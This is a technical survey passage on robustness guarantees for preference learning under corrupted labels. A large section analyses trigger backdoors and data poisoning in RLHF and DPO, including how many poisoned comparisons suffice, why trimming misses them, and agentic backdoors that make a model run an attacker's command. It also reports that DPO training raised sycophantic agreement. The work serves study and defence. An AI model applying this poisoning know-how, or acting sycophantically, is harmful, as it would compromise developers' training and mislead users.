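As in the ordinary case, the corruption term is added to the clean term and does not multiply it. Considering only the worst 20% of outcomes (α = 0.2) multiplies the clean term by 2.2 and the corruption term by 5, because a bad outcome can count up to 1/α times and an attacker can concentrate the errors on bad outcomes.

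Ni and Lai tested the method on a simulated two-step task with 20 reversals in 6,000 episodes. Under four kinds of attack, average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for corruption but weighted all comparisons equally. A method that ignored corruption also sometimes had low regret, but with 80 reversals its confidence set excluded the true reward at some point in every trial. A valid guarantee can therefore mean higher regret when the attack does little harm.

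Feedback may also come from several sources at once, including reward models. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, let each of M sources deviate from the ideal preference probabilities by a total of at most ω over the run. Their method achieves regret of order √(T/M) + ω, and they prove that no method can do better in the worst case. A learner that pools the labels as if they were uncorrupted can have regret of order ω√T. With T = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 50, the two regrets are 100 and 5,000, ignoring constants.

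A constant bias eventually exceeds any fixed corruption budget. If a reward model's probabilities are off by 0.05 in every comparison, the errors add up to ω = 500 after 10,000 rounds and 5,000 after 100,000, so the bound on the average loss per round does not shrink to zero as the rounds increase.

### How errors persist when a model labels the next round

In *self-rewarding* training, one model both writes the answers and ranks them, so errors in its ranking carry over into the labels. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for small models that marks the answer with the higher DPO-implied reward, log(π/π₀), as the winner. These labels give the current model the lowest possible DPO loss, so they never contradict its ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between labelling and training converges, but the resulting ranking can be wrong.

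*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an even simpler reward, the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. With unlimited data, one round of KL-regularized training on this reward raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them so they sum to 1. Suppose β = 1 and the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. The wrong answer's probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

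Fu and colleagues prove that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. A poor model here is one that gives low probability to the answer it ranks highest, whether or not people prefer that answer. In the example, this problem fades, but the original mistake becomes almost certain. The theorem explains why self-rewarding training can be stable, but it doesn't guarantee agreement with human preferences.

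A labeller can also become less accurate without changing, because the policy starts producing answers that the labeller's training data covered poorly. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates numbered lists. After a few rounds, most answers contain long lists, and the reward model compares kinds of answer that were rare in its training data.

*Confidence filtering keeps shared errors.* Dropping comparisons on which the labeller is unsure removes many near-ties but keeps the labeller's confident mistakes. For example, 1,000 comparisons might include 100 errors among 300 near-ties and 50 more where the labeller confidently prefers a well-formatted bad answer. Removing all 300 near-ties cuts the error rate from 15% to 7.1%, but the formatting errors rise from 5% to 7.1% of the comparisons.

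Filtering by agreement between several models has the same weakness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges chose structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. People may like structure too, so these choices may not all be errors.

### An illustrative recursion

A simple recursion shows how much persistence matters. It is an illustration and does not come from a theorem or from data. Let e(t) be the share of wrong labels in round t, let ε be the share of new errors in each round, and let r be the fraction of the previous round's error rate that carries over:

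e(t+1) = ε + r · e(t).

For r below 1, the error rate settles at ε/(1 − r). With ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.10 for r = 0.5 and 0.50 for r = 0.9. Halving ε would halve both limits. Lowering r from 0.9 to 0.8 would also halve the limit, from 0.50 to 0.25.

This difference can be hard to see in short experiments. If there are no errors at the start, the error rate is 8.8% for r = 0.5 and 13.6% for r = 0.9 after three rounds, and 10% and 33% after ten.

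To estimate r, a developer could run two copies of the same training process and reverse an extra 10% of labels in one copy for a single round. In the next round, trusted annotators would label a random sample of comparisons from each copy. The difference between the two error rates, divided by 10%, estimates r. With 1,000 audited comparisons per copy and error rates between 10% and 20%, the standard error is about 0.15, which is small enough to distinguish an r of 0.5 from 0.9 but not from 0.7.

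Watching the error rate rise in a single run would not distinguish new errors from inherited ones. The audit should also sample labels before any confidence filter and report error rates by topic and style. The experiment should include systematic errors as well as random flips, since the flips may mostly disappear after one round while a preference for long answers persists.

### Repeated DPO with flipped labels

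In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds of DPO on prompts from HH-RLHF. After each round, the current policy wrote new answers, a fixed 13-billion-parameter reward model ranked them, and Fu and Xue reversed a set share of the labels at random. Each round's policy became the reference policy for the next. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

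| Labels flipped | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | DPO, round 3 | Merging, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

The largest fall, from 49.2 to 42.8, occurs when 70% of labels are flipped. But when most labels are wrong, DPO should make the model worse, and more rounds should make it worse still. When 50% are flipped, the labels contain no information about which answer is better.

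The rows below 50% apply to a developer whose labels are mostly correct. With clean labels, the third round raises the win rate by 1.9 points. With 10% flips it lowers the win rate by 1.8 points, and with 30% flips by 2.2 points, which is nearly all the gain from the second round. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these drops are weak evidence on their own. At 10% flips, other measures fell further between rounds two and three. The win rate on prompts from UltraFeedback dropped from 57.4 to 51.1, and a length-controlled win rate dropped from 28.7 to 23.4.

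The reward model never changes, so the experiment does not test whether a labeller inherits errors. Bad labels can affect later rounds only through the policy, which generates the next round's answers and serves as the reference for that round.

The last column shows Fu and Xue's remedy, which averages the parameters of all the policies so far, with learned weights, and uses the merged model as the next reference. With 10% of labels flipped, this does better than averaging with equal weights (63.7) or using the debiased loss (65.9). But merging also adds 6.9 points with clean labels, compared with 8.7 at 10% flips and 5.7 at 30%, so much of its benefit seems to come from steadier training in general rather than from resistance to wrong labels.

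### Correcting the data instead of the model

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested errors that follow patterns. They had a small language model write demonstrations for a larger one and then choose between the larger model's answers. The small model's mistakes come from faulty reasoning, so they tend to recur on similar problems. On mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, several rounds of DPO on those choices improved the model trained on the demonstrations little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

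On the mathematics task, DPO from the same starting model did help when the comparisons were always correct. When the comparisons were unreliable, DPO needed a large β to avoid learning the labeller's mistakes, but this also kept the trained model too close to the starting model to unlearn the errors in the demonstrations.

*Iterative label refinement* uses the same unreliable comparisons differently:

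1. Train a model on the demonstrations.
2. Have it write an alternative to each demonstration.
3. Ask the unreliable labeller which of the two is better, and replace the demonstration if the alternative wins.
4. Train a new model on the revised demonstrations and repeat.

This method improved on the starting model in all four settings with a small model as supervisor, and it did better than DPO. It also did better when people working under time limits supplied the demonstrations and comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter model. One likely reason is that a wrong comparison only swaps one demonstration for another, whereas in DPO it pushes the model directly towards the worse answer. The labelling model stayed fixed in these simulations too.

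### Consistency checks in self-rewarding training

*CREAM* studies a labeller that changes between rounds. Wang and colleagues suspect that accumulated bias explains why the gains from self-rewarding shrink after a few rounds in models of about 7 billion parameters. In their method, the current model and the previous round's model both rank the same answers. The method then trains on a mixture of each label and its reverse, giving the reverse more weight the more the two rankings disagree.

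This is label smoothing, with disagreement between rounds replacing the flip rate. Smoothing suits near-ties, the cases Wang and colleagues address, and it improved both consistency and performance. Labels from an outside reward model still gave the best results overall.

*ConsistRM* (2026) trains a reward model without human labels by rewarding it for consistent verdicts and critiques. The resulting models did better on benchmarks that include human preferences from Chatbot Arena than the same Qwen3 models trained on human-labelled data. Consistency can therefore be a useful signal of accuracy.

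Taking the majority of a model's own labels can help or hurt, depending on the kind of error. If the model picks the better answer 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of nine attempts is right 90% of the time. If a bias makes it pick the better answer only 40% of the time on some kind of comparison, the majority is wrong 73% of the time. The average benchmark score can rise while accuracy on the comparisons affected by the bias falls.

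### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it leaves | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human labels, weighted by uncertainty | inherited errors and poor coverage | new human errors and attacks | regret linear in C, for linear rewards |
| Restarting from the base model | damage stored in the model's parameters | errors stored in the data | none for refinement |
| Merging checkpoints | sudden shifts in the reference policy | errors common to all checkpoints | none |
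| Retaining old human data | loss of the original preferences | poor coverage of new answers | none for adding it to later rounds |
| Checking consistency between rounds | unstable labels on near-ties | biases that both rounds share | convergence, but not to correct labels |
| Fitting the labeller once to human labels | repeated inheritance of errors | errors in the original labels | iterative Square χPO |

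A modest share of human labels can greatly reduce the error rate if errors persist strongly between rounds. In the recursion with r = 0.9, suppose people supply a fifth of each round's labels and also make errors at a rate of 5%. The carry-over falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the error rate settles at 18% instead of 50%. Reusing old human comparisons would lower the carry-over in the same way, but they cannot correct the labeller on new kinds of answer. *CREAM* keeps a loss on the original demonstrations in every round, although its tests do not isolate the effect of that loss.

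Restarting training works best when the data is also corrected, as in iterative label refinement, because a new model trained on the previous model's labels would learn the same mistakes.

Iterative Square χPO has a proven guarantee for training in rounds when the labels are subject to Huber contamination. Zhou and colleagues fit a preference model once to the human labels. The policy then improves by competing against itself on unlabelled prompts, with penalties for moving far from the reference policy or from the previous round's policy. No round creates new training labels for the preference model, so the model's errors cannot feed back into its own training.

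The theorem bounds the *duality gap*, which measures how badly another policy could beat the learned one and is at most 2. More unlabelled prompts reduce one part of the bound, but the bound never falls below √(ε · log|Π|), where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. For log-linear policies, log|Π| is roughly the number of features. With 384 features and ε = 1%, this minimum is about 1.96, ignoring constants, which is so close to the largest possible gap that the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

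## Why a good average guarantee still permits trigger backdoors

A *trigger backdoor* is learned behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a pattern the attacker chose, such as a rare string of characters. Most policy guarantees bound the suboptimality gap, which is an average over ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can still satisfy the guarantee.

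### The argument step by step

1. The guarantee bounds the average loss of reward over prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts.
2. Under that distribution, prompts with the trigger have a total probability of τ.
3. On any one prompt, a policy can lose at most R, the range of the reward.
4. A policy that gives the worst possible answer to every triggered prompt, and matches a good policy everywhere else, therefore has an average gap at most τR larger than the good policy's.

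If τ is one in a million and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the backdoor adds at most 0.000001 to the gap. At ε = 1%, the proved lower bound on the gap is of order 0.01, about 10,000 times as large. Even with clean data, a sampling error of √(d/n) with d = 384 features falls to one in a million only after about 4 × 10¹⁴ comparisons. A test on 10,000 random prompts has a 1% chance of including the trigger.

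The argument shows that a backdoor is compatible with the guarantee, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. The average is misleading because τ describes ordinary users, whereas an attacker can put the trigger in every prompt they send, or on a web page that an agent will read.

Giving catastrophic answers a much lower reward doesn't solve the problem. A reward of −10,000 would raise τR to 0.01, but it would also loosen the theorems' bounds, which have the curvature constant γ in the denominator, because γ shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows.

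### Does a bound on the parameters cover every prompt?

Some theorems give bounds that hold for each prompt, not only on average. With uniform coverage, Zhou and colleagues bound the distance between the fitted and true reward weights by a constant times ε/(γξ). In a linear model, the error in the reward difference between two answers to any prompt is at most this distance times the length of their feature difference, so a small enough distance would rule out a backdoor. Yang and colleagues bound the KL divergence from clean DPO for each prompt separately.

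But the parameter error is small only if clean data cover the trigger. Suppose the reward has two features. The first is an answer's harmfulness score, and the second is the same score but set to zero unless the prompt contains the trigger. (A feature of the prompt alone would cancel when the two answers are compared.) If 0.01% of clean comparisons contain the trigger, the second feature varies only in those comparisons, so ξ is about 0.0001. At ε = 1%, the ratio ε/ξ is 100, and dividing by γ multiplies it by at least four. If reward differences are only about 2, a bound this large doesn't rule out a backdoor. Yang and colleagues' bound has the same weakness because it divides by the smallest eigenvalue of the retained comparisons' covariance.

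Suppose ten honest comparisons in a dataset of 100,000 contain the trigger, and an attacker may corrupt 1,000 comparisons, 100 times that number. An attacker who can only flip labels can reverse all the honest evidence about the trigger with ten flips.

An attacker who can add comparisons can do even more. Suppose honest annotators prefer the safe answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. The attacker adds 1,000 comparisons that contain the trigger and favour the harmful answer. Only ten honest comparisons contain the trigger, and nine of them favour the safe answer. Logistic regression then gives the harmful answer a 99.1% chance of winning when the trigger is present. The other 98,990 comparisons, which lack the trigger, determine the first weight, so the model's predictions on ordinary prompts do not change.

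The added comparisons also distort measured coverage. The trigger now appears in about 1% of the data, so a developer who estimates ξ from the corrupted dataset would get a ratio of about 1 instead of 100. If no clean comparison contains the trigger, the true ξ is zero and the theorem does not apply.

### Why the poisoned labels stop looking wrong

Redescending losses reduce the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability, and trimming removes them. In the example, once the model has learned the trigger, it assigns each poisoned label a probability of 99.1%. The least likely labels in the dataset are the nine honest ones that favour the safe answer despite the trigger. Trimming 1% of the data therefore removes none of the poisoned labels. It removes those nine first, then 991 of the roughly 11,800 honest minority labels on ordinary prompts.

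Trimming before the model learns the trigger works only slightly better. A model that has learned the ordinary preference but ignores the trigger gives each poisoned label a probability of 12%, the same as each honest minority label. Removing 1,000 of these labels at random would remove about 78 poisoned ones. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) reports that repeated trimming has worked against backdoors in practice when clean examples had lower losses than poisoned ones. Preference data often don't meet this condition because honest people disagree.

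Real models can learn poisoned labels just as thoroughly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models with one pass of DPO on HH-RLHF after poisoning 10% of the comparisons. Both models came to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training comparisons. But the backdoor worked on only 30% of new triggered prompts for one model and 7% for the other, possibly because DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without necessarily making it likely. Low losses on the poisoned comparisons therefore can't be used to detect the poisoning or to measure how well the attack worked.

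Filtering by features can succeed where these methods fail, because it doesn't depend on the labels. In the example, the mean square of the trigger feature is 0.0001 in clean data and about 0.0101 after the attack. A filter that rescales each direction by its variance in trusted data would detect a hundredfold increase. *Spectral signatures*, a defence that Manoj and Blum describe, similarly removes the points that contribute most to unusually high variance.

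This requires several conditions:

- The features come from a network that the poisoned data did not train, and they register the trigger.
- The attacker adds or edits comparisons. Flipping labels on existing comparisons leaves their variance unchanged.
- The poisoned comparisons share a direction. A trigger with many different forms spreads its effect over many directions.
- There are enough poisoned comparisons. With 250 in a million, the mean square rises only from 0.0001 to 0.00035.

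### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the first detailed study of this threat in RLHF, found that the reward model was easy to corrupt but the final policy was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr added a trigger word to some prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness data and reversed the labels on those comparisons. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher.

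| Data poisoned | Ordinary prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall at any poisoning rate, so a standard test would have missed the attack. Poisoning 0.5% of the data took 212 comparisons. To get the backdoor through reinforcement learning and into the policy, Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the data, or 3% if they targeted a single harmful topic. They also assumed that the developer would reuse the poisoned prompts during reinforcement learning.

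Later work on other kinds of training suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, so a required share of 5% may offer little reassurance even to a developer with a very large dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In supervised fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how well an attack with a given number of poisoned examples worked.

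Souly and colleagues did not test preference learning, but if the number of bad examples an attack needs stays fixed there too, a guarantee stated in terms of ε will improve as the dataset grows without the attack becoming harder. For example, 250 bad comparisons give ε = 0.25% in a dataset of 100,000 and 0.0025% in one of 10 million, which lowers a bias floor proportional to ε by a factor of 100. Rando and Tramèr did find signs that the share of bad examples matters in RLHF. Training for two passes at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, although the model saw more poisoned prompts in total. But the second pass repeated the same examples instead of adding new ones, so this result does not settle whether the share or the number matters.

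No single number of poisoned fine-tuning examples is a safe threshold. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the number fixed in each of three settings and found attack success rates from 3% to 80%, depending on which examples were chosen. An attacker who chooses examples well may need far fewer than experiments with random ones suggest.

A backdoor can also enter before preference training begins. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for several models, then trained those models on clean data to act as command-line agents. With ordinary-looking file paths as the trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts before DPO and 91.3% after it. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary prompts, and its general abilities matched those of an unpoisoned model.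 Because the DPO data were clean, ε was zero and any guarantee about corrupted preferences held trivially. DPO builds on the reference policy's probabilities, and comparisons without the trigger provided little training signal to change what the model did when the trigger appeared.

The file paths also worked as triggers when they differed from those in the poisoned text. *GREAT* (2025) studies similar generalization in RLHF, to triggers absent from the poisoned data. A broad class of triggers gives an attacker more flexibility, but it also raises τ. If the class covers 1% of ordinary prompts, the backdoor can cause an average loss of up to 0.01R, and testers are much more likely to encounter it.

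### Bounding the worst group or the worst trigger

A *worst-group* guarantee bounds the average loss within each group of prompts instead of across all prompts. If triggered prompts form one of the groups, a policy that always fails on them has a gap of R in that group, regardless of τ.

A guarantee for each group requires the developer to define the groups in advance and have enough clean data in each. An attacker with 1,000 corrupted comparisons can put all of them in one group, so every group needs at least 9,000 clean comparisons to keep the corrupted share at 10% or less. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons therefore allows at most 11 groups, far fewer than the number of possible trigger strings.

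Manoj and Blum analyse a version for known triggers. The learner scores each training example by its worst loss over all listed triggers and minimizes the average score. A poisoned example then conflicts with clean examples to which the learner has added the same trigger. With enough data, the learner gets either a classifier that resists the listed triggers or a loss high enough to reveal the corruption. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the loss rose with the share of poisoned examples.

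The theorem covers binary classification and assumes that some classifier in the model's class fits every honest label. Preference data break this assumption. In the earlier example, 12% of honest labels go against the better answer, so a high loss would not by itself indicate an attack. A version for preferences would need to compare the loss with the level expected from honest disagreement, and Manoj and Blum do not provide such a version.

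### Voting among models trained on separate data

Partition certificates don't require a list of triggers. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into disjoint parts, train one model on each and take a majority vote. Changing one training example affects only one model. In the worst case, that model's vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The result therefore can't change after any k changes if the lead is at least 2k + 1. If the vote is 17 to 3, the lead is 14, so changing any six examples can't alter the result.

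The certificate applies to one prompt at a time, so it does not depend on τ. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers inputs with a trigger, provided the trigger would have no effect on models trained on clean data. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot check triggered prompts in advance, but can compute the lead for each prompt as it arrives and refuse to act when the lead is small.

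In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) apply the method to preference learning. They divided HH-RLHF into 20 parts, trained a model on each with DPO, and had the models vote on every token, the word or word fragment generated at each step. The table shows the share of test prompts with a certificate for the first token of the answer, for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model.

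| Comparisons changed | First token cannot change | First token cannot become a chosen harmful one | Same, counted over batches of 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 70.2% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 9 | 45.5% | 54.8% | 99.0% |

The last column looks much stronger because it assumes that one attack must work on many prompts at once. It gives the minimum share of prompts in a batch that stay safe under any single attack. This is another average, and a backdoor may need only one of the other prompts. The middle two columns are more relevant to an attacker with a single target, but they come from ordinary test prompts and don't show how large the lead would be on triggered ones. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

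Certificates also weaken quickly as the certified text gets longer. With a better voting rule, the OLMo models' answers were certified to stay the same for an average of 8.1 tokens when one comparison could be changed, but for only 0.8 tokens when nine could.

Even if they vote unanimously, 20 models can withstand at most nine changes. Withstanding 250 changes would take at least 501 models, and splitting 100,000 comparisons among them would leave each with about 200. Withstanding 1,000 would take 2,001 models with about 50 comparisons each, which may be too few to learn the preferences at all. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, and the voting models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, no defence can do better by more than a constant factor.

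Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 models for a simpler supervised task, choosing which software tool to call. The median certificate covered 249 changes, or 0.5% of the training set. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for a model without this training. But each answer took 150 seconds on a single processor instead of 0.3 seconds.

Voting also helped against a practical attack in which the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the certified limit. It cut the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%, though this result covers only one attack and is not a guarantee. Voting offers no protection against a backdoor already in the pretrained network, because every model starts from that same network.

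A certificate that accounts for how each model learns may need fewer parts. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that ten parts sometimes gave stronger guarantees against label flips than 1,000. Its certificates apply to classifiers based on infinitely wide networks, and nobody has extended them to preference-trained language models.

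### Leaving no room for a second rule

A model can contain a backdoor only if it can follow one rule on ordinary inputs and another on triggered ones. Manoj and Blum measure this ability with *memorization capacity*, the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that the model class can label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. They prove that a backdoor of the kind they define is possible if and only if this capacity, counted over the triggers available to the attacker, is at least one.

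For a linear classifier with d features whose clean data vary in only s directions, the capacity is at least d − s. With 4,096 features and data that vary in 1,000 directions, an attacker could plant at least 3,096 backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples needed does not grow with the amount of clean data, which agrees with the experiments of Souly and colleagues. If d is sufficiently larger than s, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to know what the clean data look like.

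The capacity is zero for linear classifiers when the clean data fill a solid region of the feature space. A developer could try to get closer to zero by keeping only the directions that trusted data cover, but the model would then lose any rare feature that matters for legitimate requests. More flexible models can have spare capacity even when the data fill the space. One example is a classifier on a line that can switch its answer more often than the true rule does.

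These results do not carry over directly to preference learning, because they also assume that honest labels contain no errors. Under that assumption, with zero capacity, a poisoned label has to contradict clean ones, so the poisoning is detectable because no model can fit every label. In preference learning, honest labels can also contradict each other, so a contradiction does not by itself reveal poisoning. In the linear example, the clean data included ten comparisons with the trigger, but the 1,000 poisoned labels outweighed the ten honest ones.

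### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An average guarantee can sometimes be turned into one that holds for every input. Earlier work proved that an attacker who supplies a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to neutralize such backdoors without looking for them, if the true labels follow a simple enough rule.

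Suppose the correct output is nearly a linear function of the input, and we want a prediction for an input x* that may contain a trigger. Their method never queries the model at x* itself:

1. Pick two random points on a line through x*, in such a way that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input.
2. Ask the model for its outputs at both points.
3. Extend the straight line through those outputs to x*.
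4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

A model that is accurate on average will usually be accurate at both points, regardless of its output at x*. Querying points close to x*, as *randomized smoothing* does, would not be safe because the attacker could have corrupted that whole neighbourhood.

This method loses precision because, in high dimensions, the two random points tend to lie close together and far from x*, so small errors grow when the line is extended. The basic theorem requires outputs accurate to δ/(20d) on most inputs to give a prediction accurate to δ. With d = 384 features and δ = 0.1, the outputs must be accurate to 0.000013, which is far smaller than the bias floors for corrupted preference data. For polynomial rules, the loss of precision grows exponentially with the degree.

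The method also requires a known distribution of inputs, such as a uniform one over a convex region. Language does not meet this requirement, because a point between the features of two prompts may not correspond to any text. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for functions with numerical or Boolean inputs, and they present these results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day work on real models. They do not consider preference learning.

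## Checking a guarantee against a real training pipeline

A theorem about corrupted preferences applies to a training run only if the run meets the theorem's assumptions. Most of these theorems assume that people label a fixed set of comparisons and that a single optimization on those labels produces the final model. Two open projects with detailed published recipes train their models quite differently.

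### Where the labels come from

The Allen Institute for AI trained its reasoning model Olmo 3 Think by supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the DPO stage used 200,000 comparisons and no human labels. For each prompt, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. Reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked the answers to roughly four fifths of these prompts, which covered mathematics, code and precise instructions, and a language model graded the rest.

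Amazon's Rufus-Air has 106 billion parameters and went through eight training stages. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, put RLHF last because a learned reward is especially easy to exploit. They used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but did not train on its preference labels. A public reward model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* family scored Rufus-Air's own answers. The data behind that family include 40 million comparisons, 26 million of them curated by a mixture of human checks and language-model judges. Auditing the HH-RLHF labels to assess Rufus-Air would therefore mean checking labels that its RLHF stage did not use.

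Other projects still collect human labels but process them heavily. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) keeps the three annotations that agree most for each comparison and leaves ties out of reward-model training. *HPSv3* (2025), which covers images, collects 9 to 19 labels per pair and trains only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeds 95%. For open-ended tasks, some developers have a language model score answers against a *rubric*, a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes training depend strongly on the grader's quality.

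### Seven assumptions to check

| Assumption | Published practice | How to measure the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | training also changes the network that computes the features | compare the held-out accuracy of a linear reward on frozen features with that of the fine-tuned model |
| Bradley–Terry labels | the label depends on which model wrote the answer, or on filtered votes | collect ten or more labels on a sample of comparisons and compare the shares with the model's predictions |
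| Known ε | the recipes for Olmo 3 and Rufus-Air do not use one | take an upper limit from access records; relabelling measures only disagreement |
| Coverage | the data contain other models' answers, or a reward model scores new kinds of answer | compute ξ on frozen features, and check the labeller's accuracy on the trained model's own answers |
| Global optimization | developers stop early and choose among checkpoints | for a linear model, measure the final gradient; for a network, only the spread between runs is available |
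| Bounded rewards | reward scores have no fixed limit | find the largest fitted reward difference |
| A single round | several later stages change the same parameters | repeat the tests after every stage |

A frozen encoder can give two different responses the same features. In the SHP experiment by Yang and colleagues, 35,256 of the 160,000 training comparisons had a feature difference of zero. A log-linear policy cannot learn anything from these comparisons, so flipping their labels has no effect on it. A fine-tuned language model is trained on the text itself, so these labels would affect it, and so would flipping them.

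Labeling each comparison using only the votes that agree most exaggerates preferences. Suppose five people vote on a comparison and the developer keeps three matching votes. If each person prefers A with probability 60%, the kept label is A 68% of the time. A 90% preference becomes 99%, which raises the log-odds from 2.2 to 4.8. In the Olmo 3 Think data, the larger model's answer always wins, so a model that can recognize the larger model's style can keep reducing the loss by increasing the margin. The result then depends on when training stops, and *Olmo 3* reports that early stopping is important.

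Training on a dataset can produce unwanted behaviour even when nobody has tampered with the data. The preference data for the chat version of Olmo 3 contained 125,000 comparisons between a stronger and a weaker model, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 from longer conversations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-judged comparisons alone gave a lower rate than training on the stronger-versus-weaker ones alone. A bound that depends on ε, the fraction of corrupted labels, would not have predicted the increase, because no attacker was involved.

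Chang and colleagues tried prompts from HelpSteer3, which are more varied than those in HH-RLHF, but the reward model could not score the answers reliably. Reward rose slowly, and the trained model got worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following. A large and varied set of prompts therefore doesn't ensure coverage if the labeller cannot judge the answers.

A guarantee for DPO applies to the model at the end of DPO, and later training can change that model. Olmo 3 Think's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 78.6% after DPO, 74.2% after reinforcement learning and 69.1% after a longer reinforcement-learning run. Most policy theorems for DPO also use a KL penalty to define the best policy, and Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement-learning stage had none.

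### Putting numbers into a bound

For a linear reward, the analysis by Zhou and colleagues gives a bias floor proportional to √(dκ) · √ε/γ when the data cover only the target policy, and to ε/(γξ) under uniform coverage. If log-odds are at most 5, 1/γ is about 150. The table omits the theorems' unspecified constants and assumes d = 384 features and the most favourable coverage, which is κ = 1 in the third column and ξ = 1/384 in the fourth.

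| ε | √ε/γ | √(dκ) · √ε/γ | ε/(γξ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 295 | 578 |
| 0.1% | 4.8 | 93 | 58 |
| 0.01% | 1.5 | 29 | 5.8 |
| 0.001% | 0.5 | 9.3 | 0.6 |

With rewards in this range, no policy can be more than 5 below the best, so a bound above 5 is *vacuous*, meaning that it would hold for any policy. At ε = 1%, √ε/γ is three times the range even before multiplying by √(dκ). Only the last row under uniform coverage gives a useful figure, and its corruption rate of 0.001% amounts to two labels in a dataset of 200,000 comparisons.

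A limit of 5 may also be too low. In the data Chang and colleagues examined, the reward model scored preferred answers above rejected ones by an average of 4.2 in HH-RLHF, 5.0 in Arena Human Preference and 6.7 in HelpSteer3. These differences are log-odds under the Bradley–Terry model. The difference in at least one HelpSteer3 comparison must be as large as the average, so if the scores are right, 1/γ is at least 775 for that dataset.

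A vacuous bound leaves open whether a method works, so the developer has to test it. Suppose the true reward difference in a large group of identical comparisons is 1, and an attacker reverses 1% of the labels. The share favouring the better answer falls from 73.1% to 72.1%, and the estimated difference falls from 1 to 0.95. That error of 0.05 is about 300 times smaller than √ε/γ. The bound is larger because it also has to cover comparisons where the logistic curve is nearly flat and attacks concentrated on a rare feature, and this group has neither.

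### The scale of the experiments

| Work | What training adjusted | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, main experiment | 384 weights on frozen sentence embeddings | 160,000 comparisons |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-large, 0.8 billion parameters | 1,697 comparisons, including the test set |
| Yeh and Li, main experiment | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | four public datasets |
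| *Olmo 3*, Think model | 32 billion parameters | 200,000 comparisons |
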